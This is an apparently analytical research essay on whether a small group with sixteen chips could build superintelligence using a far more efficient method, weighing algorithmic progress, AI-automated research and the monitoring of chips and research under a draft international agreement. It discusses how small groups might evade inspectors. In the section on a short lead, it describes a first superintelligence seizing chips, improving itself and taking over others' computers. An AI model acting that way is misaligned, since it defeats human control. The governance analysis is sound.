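Byrnes's scenario assumes that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. When he published it in June 2025, he wrote that the world would probably learn quite soon whether this was true. The evidence since then mostly counts against the assumption but hasn't settled the question. The best LLMs now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, where TRM had beaten several of their predecessors, and they can work without help on much longer tasks than before. Developers achieved this mainly by extending existing methods.

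Byrnes believes that LLMs get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them to what people already know. Training on problems with checkable answers challenges that claim, because a model can learn from solutions that no person wrote. But better scores on puzzles don't show that LLMs could pass his test of building a billion-dollar business without help. He added a note to the essay in July 2026 about the pace of LLM progress and left his prediction unchanged. "Never" is harder to defend than it was in mid-2025, but nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

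If LLMs do lead to superintelligence, a cheaper method would matter less for who builds one first and more for what happens afterwards. A large company would already have a superintelligence, which could look for the cheaper method itself and run it in the company's data centres. The small group could no longer be first, but it might still build a rival, and so might thousands of others if the method became public. The success of LLMs could also delay the discovery of the cheaper method, because companies with a working approach would have less reason to fund research into others.

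If an agreement stopped large training runs before LLMs reached superintelligence, it would no longer matter whether they could have got there with another hundred times the compute, because nobody would be allowed to try. The ban would also encourage the search for methods that work on small machines, and some former employees of the large companies might continue that search in secret.

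## Whether a small group could find it, develop it and stay ahead

Even if a method exists that needs only a thousandth of the usual compute, a group with sixteen chips would still have to find it and turn it into a working superintelligence, either before organisations with thousands of times as many chips or in spite of them. Small teams have often found new methods, but they have a much poorer record of developing them and staying ahead.

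### Finding an idea and seeing its worth

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether developers could keep improving LLMs if regulators restricted their access to powerful hardware. Josephson (2025), one of the team, summarised the results in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* for Epoch AI's newsletter. He calls an improvement compute-independent if it helps small models and goes on helping larger ones, and compute-dependent if it does little good, or even harm, until the developer has a lot of compute.

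The team read the papers behind successive families of models, then trained a version of GPT-2 cut down to 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The team classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and cites gains of 10- to 50-fold from it at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain to compute-dependent improvements, and concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

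A critic replied that researchers had found the biggest improvements with very little compute. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention (which reduces the memory a Transformer needs while producing text) all first appeared in papers whose largest runs used around 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that in under half an hour. The critic also noted that the team had tested only one compute-dependent improvement, multi-query attention, and had judged it by prediction error. Multi-query attention is meant to save memory, so that test couldn't have detected its benefit.

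The critic is right about where the ideas came from, but finding an idea is different from recognising its value. Multi-query attention appeared in 2019, when most models were small enough that few people worried about memory, and became important in much larger models such as Google's PaLM. Someone could have calculated the memory saving in advance. For improvements that reduce error, researchers can train a series of small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute.

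A group with 2×10^23 FLOP a year could run 2,000 tests of new ideas if each took 10^20 FLOP. But it couldn't check whether a promising trend continues to the scale of Grok 4, and it would probably discard an idea that had no effect below 10^24 FLOP.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, took a broader sample of 36 improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer experiments, including all the variations its inventors tried, took 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements took negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. A limit of eight H100s per researcher would still have allowed about half of the improvements.

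These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the papers built on, and later work to confirm that an idea holds up at scale. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller tests and stopped the bad ones sooner. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects a typical improvement in 2028 to take 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could supply in five years.

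Noam Shazeer co-wrote all three papers that the critic mentioned, which is good evidence that discovery can depend more on a few people than on thousands of chips. But he wrote them at Google, where colleagues could scale up whatever looked promising, and all three are public.

### Thirty person-years, or millions

Byrnes guesses that once a new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, which ten people could finish in three years at most. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. By his reading, the scenario implies millions of person-years of research for the same stretch, most of it done by AI systems.

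His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a compact core. He also argues that a brain-like method would get no head start from imitating people, so any problem that could keep it from becoming superintelligent would have to be solved before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. For progress to be slow after that point, some obstacle would have to allow impressive results, prevent superintelligence, and take hundreds of person-years to fix, and he can't think of one. If researchers get stuck on a detail, they can look it up in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

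For a group with sixteen chips, compute is an obvious answer to his question. Byrnes expects training a system to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. At the low end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain's compute, sixteen H100s could get through thirty years of learning in 17 days, and the group could attempt this about forty times in two years. At Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a single attempt would take nearly five years, so even if the researchers needed only thirty person-years of thought, they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

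Greenblatt objects that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. The main ideas behind LLMs are also simple enough to explain in a short guide, yet it took years of research to get from the first Transformers to present systems. He expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, perhaps with parts missing or an inefficient implementation, and to become more useful in several stages. Owners of large clusters could make up for the inefficiency with more chips, so he expects them to get useful results first.

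If Greenblatt is right, the small group has to do much of the work after other people have noticed that the method is promising and started competing with it. The history of LLMs supports him, though Byrnes would say that LLMs are a poor guide because so much of their progress came from data and scale. Even on Byrnes's account, the 30 person-years exclude everything needed to reach the first impressive result, which he thinks is most of the work.

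### What DeepSeek-V3 took

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a company matching much richer competitors with clever methods. According to Josephson, the final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with American export rules. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $5.6 million. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, eleven times as many.

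This shows that good methods can overcome a large disadvantage in hardware. But DeepSeek was small only in comparison with companies like Meta. Its training run would have taken sixteen H800s twenty years, and finishing it in two months would take about 1,900.

The 2.788 million hours also leave out chip purchases, salaries and earlier experiments, which may well have used most of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs, and a later estimate of similar proportions at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's work on V3 followed that pattern, it took nearly 28 million chip-hours in total, which would take sixteen chips about two centuries.

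If a small group kept the same proportion, a tenth of its yearly compute, for the final run, it would have 2×10^22 FLOP, and the saving it needed to match Grok 4 would rise from 2,500-fold to 25,000-fold. A group could skip most of the experiments if it already knew exactly what to build, but a group developing a new method doesn't know that yet.

DeepSeek also relied heavily on other people's research. It had developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett catalogued for V3. Josephson adds that the most valuable methods in V3 work best at large scale, so a group with far fewer chips would gain less from copying them.

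### Other people's compute

Small groups have produced some impressive models by distilling larger ones, which works because a large model's answers are unusually good training material. A web page shows only one way to finish a sentence, and it often includes errors and irrelevant text. A large model can produce a worked solution to any problem the group chooses, and if the group has the model's parameters, it can also see the probability the model gave every possible next word. The small model can then learn directly from patterns that the large model needed trillions of words to find.

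Suppose a group uses 10^22 FLOP to distil a model that someone else trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. Anyone who wanted to repeat the result from scratch would need 50,000 times as much compute as the group used.

Distillation can help the group catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead, because the small model mostly learns what the large one can already do. Further training on problems with checkable answers can make the small model better than the large one, at least on those problems, but the group then has to supply the compute and the new ideas itself.

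It also makes the group dependent on what large developers allow. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the two main forms of access in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A company that sells access over the internet can charge users, monitor them and cut them off. A company that releases the parameters gives up that control permanently. If large developers stopped releasing models, or an agreement stopped them from training new ones, small groups could keep working with the models they already had, but those models would stay at the level they had reached.

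### AI systems as researchers

A small group can now use AI to do some of its research. The largest companies said that by late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of theirs.

Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company also reported that each engineer merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its model Claude Mythos Preview with those of its human researchers, the model did better 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude led, and put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

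OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Several of these figures measure activity, and people often misjudge their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found smaller gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, but it also relied on the workers' own estimates.

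In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the one question the researchers gave it. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that an AI system can carry out a whole project without producing research that a specialist would accept.

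METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which is close to what a group with sixteen chips would be doing. People had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in speed. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but made almost no progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was only one run, but it suggests that a small group couldn't buy a major discovery by leaving agents running.

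### Whether scarce chips hold research back

If AI systems can improve AI methods, and better methods produce better AI systems, progress might speed up without new chips. Forethought has published several papers on this possibility. A group that could achieve this on sixteen chips would get around its biggest disadvantage, which is its shortage of chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the process into steps and asks whether the effect grows or shrinks each time round. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort appears to produce about the same percentage increase in efficiency. When efficiency rises 2.7-fold, capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. The unknown is how much one extra point helps research. If it raises research effort by a fraction r, then acceleration can sustain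 itself when

1 × 6.5 × r > 1

so r has to be more than about 0.15, or 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over that time, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point was worth about 9 per cent (1.09 multiplied by itself sixteen times is 4). METR's lower estimates give only 2 to 4 per cent. So the process didn't seem to be sustaining itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

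The calculation assumes that nothing else limits research, and people disagree about whether compute would. Josephson reports an argument from Tom Davidson of Forethought that researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. As the largest training runs have grown, fewer experiments at that scale have been possible, yet progress in methods hasn't slowed. Josephson answers that the experiments now considered small are much larger than they used to be. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small for a large company, but it would have been enormous a few years ago, and it may be large enough to show which methods will work at full scale.

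OpenAI's spending fits Josephson's view, since the company probably wouldn't use 90 per cent of its research and development compute on experiments if they added little. Two economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute to measure how well one can substitute for the other, but the results were inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the answer may depend on the task. AI systems should help most where a computer can check the result quickly, and much less with something like a new architecture, which someone has to train to find out whether it works. A radically more efficient way of learning would probably be slow to test too.

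### Who gains from AI labour

Large companies have more researchers and chips than a small group, but AI labour could make up for the difference in staff. Ten people who each direct a dozen agents could write and test far more code than ten people could in 2023. As long as AI systems depend on a few talented people for direction, they may help small groups more than large ones.

But AI agents doing research need chips too. At the rate given earlier for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, sixteen H100s produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the group could run about 160 agents, with no chips left over for the agents' experiments. The group could instead pay a company for access to a better model, but it would then depend on that company for its research staff. The company could also see what the agents were working on and would be able to use every new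 model first.

The critic who replied to Josephson roughly guessed that if a developer with human researchers had a fifth of its present compute, its progress in methods might be half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut might make progress 3.5 times slower, because the developer would lose researchers as well as experiments. The reasoning is sound, even if the numbers are uncertain. The more of the research AI systems can do, the more its pace depends on how many chips a developer has, so full automation would give the largest clusters the greatest advantage.

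### A thousandfold insight, shared

Once a method becomes public, everyone can use it, including the richest developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before reaches a higher level.

The history of GPT-3 shows both effects. Training it cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. By then OpenAI was working on GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. Many more organisations could afford GPT-3's level of performance, but it was no longer the best available.

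The table shows the size of the old-method run each developer could match if someone published a method that needed a thousandth of the compute at every scale.

| Developer's budget | Before (FLOP) | After (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for a year | 2×10^23 | 2×10^26 |
| 1,000 H100s for a year | 1.25×10^25 | 1.25×10^28 |
| A run of Grok 4's size | 5×10^26 | 5×10^29 |

The group with sixteen chips would gain enormously. It could almost match Grok 4, which used to be 2,500 times out of reach. But the large company would still be 2,500 times ahead, and it would be the first to get anywhere new. (If the gain grew with compute, as the Transformer's did, the lead would be wider still.)

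Ho and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for capability, and their average value for the benefit of compute was 0.168. On that scale, the company's lead is 0.168 × ln 2,500, or 1.3 points, both before and after. They put progress from better methods at 0.297 points a year, so the lead equals more than four years of such progress.

Keeping the method secret would help, but the group would pull ahead only if the saving were larger than the ratio between the company's compute budget and its own. With 1,000 chips that ratio is 40, so a thousandfold saving would put the group 25 times ahead. With sixteen chips, the same saving would let the group match an old-method run of only 2×10^26 FLOP, and the company could already do 5×10^26. The group would need a saving of more than 2,500-fold just to draw level, and 12,500-fold a year later if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year.

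Pilz and colleagues mention an exception for specialised systems, which may need so little compute that budgets hardly matter. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A small group could conceivably be first in a narrow field like that, although AlphaFold itself came from DeepMind, which could have used far more compute.

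### How long a secret lasts

Large AI companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019. Pilz and colleagues say the methods spread instead through leaks, employees who change jobs, and other people having the same idea. This secrecy hurts small groups, because the companies can still read everything that academics publish.

A small group has fewer people who might leave or talk, so it may be better at keeping its own secret, but it can do much less to stop others from having the same idea. A group with few resources has to build mostly on published work, which everyone else can also read. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to come out of small experiments that researchers post openly online. After that, he thinks, tens of thousands of individuals and organisations would be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, the group that got there first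 would soon have many rivals.

The cost of computing wouldn't keep many small groups out. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated in 2025 that 3×10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later.

Large companies would also catch up quickly once they knew the method. A year's work for sixteen H100s would take the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 less than six minutes. No real training run would divide up that neatly, and engineers would need time to understand and adapt the method. Still, the group's lead would last little longer than it took others to learn what it had done.

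### What a short lead could achieve

A lead of a few months might be enough if the first superintelligence could prevent others from following. Byrnes thinks going from an obscure method to superintelligence will take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. In that case, rivals would have no warning. He also expects the first such system to become more powerful, since it could acquire more chips, improve itself, and interfere with its competitors. If it could take control of other people's computers, it would hardly matter that its makers had owned only a few.

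The size of the saving in compute matters as much after training as before it, because the argument depends on what the system could do in its first weeks on its original sixteen chips. If a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could run only six copies of a human-level mind at human speed, and a rapid takeover is much harder to imagine with six than with the "million" brilliant minds that Byrnes describes. If it takes a thousandth of that, the chips could run about 6,000 copies, and his scenario is easier to believe.

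Pilz and colleagues make a more modest version of the point for ordinary markets. In some kinds of competition, being slightly better is worth a lot. A trading program that is a little faster than its competitors can take most of the profit, and a lawyer only has to beat the other side's lawyer. A company that leads for a while can also lock in customers and keep its market position after losing its technical lead. These advantages usually go to large companies, because they tend to be first, but a small group with a big enough secret could use them too.

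### If extra compute stopped helping

Large developers would lose their advantage if more compute eventually stopped making a useful difference. This has happened with simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Programs have done this with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute can't improve them much. Pilz and colleagues explain that such a ceiling weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so smaller developers gradually catch up.

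A January 2026 brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) makes the stronger prediction that "meek" models, trained with modest resources, will approach the abilities of the best ones, because each additional dollar of compute buys less improvement than the last.

Whether this is true depends heavily on how one measures the gap. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for Transformers, a developer with 2,500 times as much compute has about half as much reducible error. Suppose the company's reducible error is 0.10 and the group's is 0.21. If both adopt a method that cuts the compute needed a thousandfold, the figures fall to about 0.05 and 0.11. The difference between them roughly halves, from 0.11 to 0.06, but the company still has about half as much reducible error as the group, and its lead on the logarithmic scale of capability is unchanged. For routine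 work the remaining difference may not matter. In research, where a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning, it might matter a lot.

Nobody knows whether there is a ceiling on general intelligence, or how far above human level it would be. If there is one and a small group reached it, the group's system would be as clever as anyone's, but a rival with a large data centre could run tens of thousands of times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to use the extra copies for defence, for example by finding and repairing software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They add that this wouldn't work everywhere. In biology, for instance, even a better system might not find a cure for something harmful that a weaker one had designed, so a small group could do great damage without being ahead.

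## What the possibility means for monitoring

Governments that wanted to stop a small group from building a superintelligence would have to find the group while it was still training its system. How they could do that depends on how much hardware the training takes.

### A limit that keeps falling

If methods improve slowly, inspectors can watch large clusters and lower the training thresholds from time to time, as the draft agreement provides. MIRI explains that a technical body would update the thresholds and could test new models in secret to check that the thresholds were still low enough. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold for up to thirty days before the United States and China had to approve the change.

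If methods improve threefold a year, then after five years a run of 4×10^21 FLOP would produce the kind of system that takes 10^24 today. To forbid the same systems, the agreement would have to ban runs that developers wouldn't have to report today. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

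The table shows how long this limit would take to reach the level of a home PC, which has a tenth to a third of the computing power of an H100.

| Annual improvement in methods | Years until the limit reaches a home PC |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | about 1 |
| 10-fold | 1.7–2.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.5–4.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 7–10 |
| 30 per cent | 15–19 |

These times are how long the draft could keep its current margin of safety without regulating home computers. They aren't predictions of when a home computer could train a superintelligence, because the draft's limits are deliberately cautious.

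Inspectors would need different methods as the limit on computing hardware fell. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws more than 12 megawatts, so satellite images and electricity records may reveal it. A cluster of 100 draws about 125 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, customs data and informants. If a home PC were enough, more than a billion machines would be suitable. Governments could then watch all computers, the people who might write the program, or the research that might lead to it. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that governments should already be looking beyond large data centres, at algorithms, data and scattered hardware.

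A sudden discovery would leave no time to adapt, and inspectors might not hear of it until someone had used it.

### A weapon anyone could make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar problem in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

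Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered an easy way to release the energy of the atom, such as passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then destroy a city, and among billions of people, some would want to.

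Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom discusses restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global government as possible remedies. He illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He warns that a government could badly misuse this system.

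A superintelligence that anyone could train at home would resemble Bostrom's easy bomb. If MIRI is right about the dangers, it would be worse in one way, because someone who wanted to cure a disease or get rich could cause a catastrophe just by training it, whereas only someone who wanted to kill people would set off the bomb. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that any technology would destroy civilization by default, though, and a learning method that needs so little computing power may not exist. If it does, governments would have to police everyone unless they prevented its discovery or its spread.

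### Why the draft agreement covers research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as hardware. One is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, by their estimate threefold a year. If this continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say trying to would be morally undesirable.

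Another problem for monitoring is that progress sometimes jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Steady progress would give signatories time to see that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a similar jump could come with little warning.

Their remaining reason is that AI approaches other than today's neural-network methods could start to work. Scher and colleagues expect these to need far less compute and admit that "the agreement would not be robust to their success". They also note that people learn from much less data than present AI systems, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist. Limits on hardware would offer little protection against a small group with a brain-like method, so protection would have to come from the limits on research.

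Article VIII of the draft sets out those limits. It covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of otherwise evading the thresholds;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted project as either banned or controlled, meaning that inspectors would monitor it. Signatories would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The division could also extend the restrictions to brain-inspired AI, the mapping of brain connections, or older approaches based on hand-written rules, if one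 of them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

### Finding the researchers

Under Article IX, which covers compliance, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they had made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations, and keep track of where people with relevant experience worked. The draft's model for this is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

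Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 named contributors to recent models from six developers, and estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in all. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a leading model. But top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

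Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement still allowed, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Countries could demand inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, but only with the consent of the agreement's governing council and no more than 20 times a year in any one country. That might be enough to check suspected data centres, but not to find small groups working at home.

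The smaller estimates count people who know how to build today's systems. A neuroscientist or an amateur programmer with a different idea might not appear on any list. *Less is More*, the paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, had a single author. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but say that work on a different approach "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Article IX would therefore work best against teams that inspectors could also find through their chips.

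### Toy models and published papers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doubts that existing efforts to delay AI are helping. He expects the next kind of AI to come from toy models and openly published papers, and he doesn't think it is feasible to regulate those. A toy model runs on a laptop, and its author may not know that it matters. A regulator would have to recognise the important paper among thousands of similar ones before anyone else acted on it.

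Scher and colleagues would start with funding and publication. They expect legal restrictions to slow dangerous work dramatically because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This is plausible for research that needs salaries, colleagues and large clusters. Restrictions would do less to stop a person who needed only a gaming PC and some free time, although that person would lose the steady supply of other people's published results.

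One of the draft's precedents for such restrictions is American export law, which treated strong encryption as a military technology until 1996. The precedent is not very encouraging. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. MIT Press later published the source code as a book, because export rules treated printed books more leniently than software. A short learning algorithm would be at least as easy to copy.

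### A cap on compute without a research ban

Forethought thinks that the record of scale-dependent gains weakens the case for banning research. If most improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones, a cap on run size also limits how much compute they can save. The threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues use would then be too high under a cap.

If the limit on clusters halved every 13 months, Forethought's rate for a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it would reach the level of a home PC in six to eight years. Without the gains from the switch to Transformers, the rate is 15 per cent a year, and it would take about 30 years. Both estimates extrapolate from small experiments, but they show how much the urgency of a research ban depends on which past gains would continue.

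The argument also implies that if a government tried to hold back algorithms while letting developers buy more chips, the ideas it was trying to hide would become more obvious every year. Forethought gives the example of an improvement that saves threefold today but would save a hundredfold in the larger runs of a few years' time, when it would be much harder to overlook.

Forethought's argument is about improvements to LLMs, and its evidence comes mainly from pretraining. It is a fairly good response to the worry about steady progress, but it has little bearing on a different method that would work on a few chips from the start.

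### Letting compute grow

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes almost the opposite policy. The nonprofit, which earlier wrote *AI 2027*, presents the new scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the nonprofit would otherwise expect. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan relies on slower research, more transparency, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

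The two governments would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both could inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that they could trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Training runs would keep growing, from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035, while regulators held back improvements in methods. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan lets computing hardware production grow up to fourfold a year and caps the American total at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. If inspectors lost track of one in a million of those, someone would have 5,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents.

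Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would have to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep the models' parameters secret. The plan argues that this would remove much of the commercial reason to look for better methods, since competitors would see each discovery immediately. Publication would also put methods within reach of secret projects. The plan very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, compared with 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a security boundary and 14 per cent if they could neither leave the data centre nor communicate with anyone outside. It accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than secret projects. Its main protection is to reduce the number of discoveries that could leak.

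A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that its plan does nothing to stop someone from finding a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm. Another participant called the objection overstated, because the plan includes direct limits on algorithmic progress. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions". The critic's narrower complaint still holds, since researchers could keep exchanging new ideas freely. Even according to the plan, a new approach would go straight to any secret projects once someone discovered it.

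A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the plan by arguing that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than leading systems have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the commenter would worry more if the plan greatly increased the effort going into such research. It might do so, because the scenario has millions or more AI systems as able as the best human experts by the mid-2030s. The plan would monitor their use in AI research, but they would also make progress in neuroscience, which the commenter admits could make a brain-like method easier to find.

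A comment written on behalf of the planners puts the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. That estimate assumes a state-sized project with about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, so it is of little use for judging whether a group with sixteen chips and a new method would be detected.

Alexander sees no way to sustain such a deal indefinitely. Once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, he writes, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could be hiding a few machines. Preventing that entirely might take measures that looked authoritarian, so the plan is to build a safe superintelligence first. One commenter on the announcement would instead restrict chips heavily and let research continue at the slower pace that allowed, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought's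 argument supports this proposal, provided that nobody finds a new method that needs little compute.

### What happened with centrifuges

Nuclear inspectors have already had to cope with a technology that made a dangerous activity much easier to hide. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs around 90 per cent. After the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each barrier raises the ratio of light to heavy molecules by at most 0.43 per cent, so a plant needs thousands of stages. The first large diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long.

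A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates far more than a barrier does, and a few dozen stages are enough. Diffusion takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each unit of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment, while modern centrifuges take around 50. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units:

Diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 = 12 million kilowatt-hours

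Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kilowatt-hours

Averaged over a year, the second figure is about 29 kilowatts, not much more than the 20 kilowatts that sixteen H100s draw. A centrifuge plant can therefore operate in an ordinary building without unusual power lines or much waste heat. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Analysts had satellite pictures of the building but hadn't known what was inside.

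Inspectors adapted by looking for other evidence. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency began wiping surfaces and testing the dust for traces of enriched uranium. In 2003 it found traces at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building. A protocol agreed in 1997 requires countries that accept it to give inspectors wider access and more information, including about centrifuge manufacturing. Exporters tightened their controls on special steels, carbon fibre and the electronics that regulate a centrifuge's speed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further, allowing inspectors to monitor uranium from the mine onwards and the production of centrifuge rotors. Intelligence also mattered, since Western governments knew about Iran's underground plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009.

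This is a good model for AI as long as dangerous training needs a few hundred specialised chips. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory, as the draft agreement proposes, instead of trying to find the site by its power use. They would miss some chips, but a would-be violator would have to buy, smuggle or steal them, and each of those leaves evidence.

The comparison with nuclear monitoring fails if a home PC is enough to build a superintelligence. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for a bomb about fiftyfold, but a bomb still takes about five tonnes of natural uranium, so inspectors could track the uranium when electricity use no longer gave a bomb program away. A better training method reduces the need for chips, which are what inspectors monitor. The other inputs are electricity and data, much of it public, and a training run leaves no radioactive dust for inspectors to detect.

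Knowledge also spread more slowly in the nuclear case. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, because precise machines are hard to build even from good drawings. Someone who copied a complete program for an ordinary computer could run it without having to build such machines.

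### The price of restricting research

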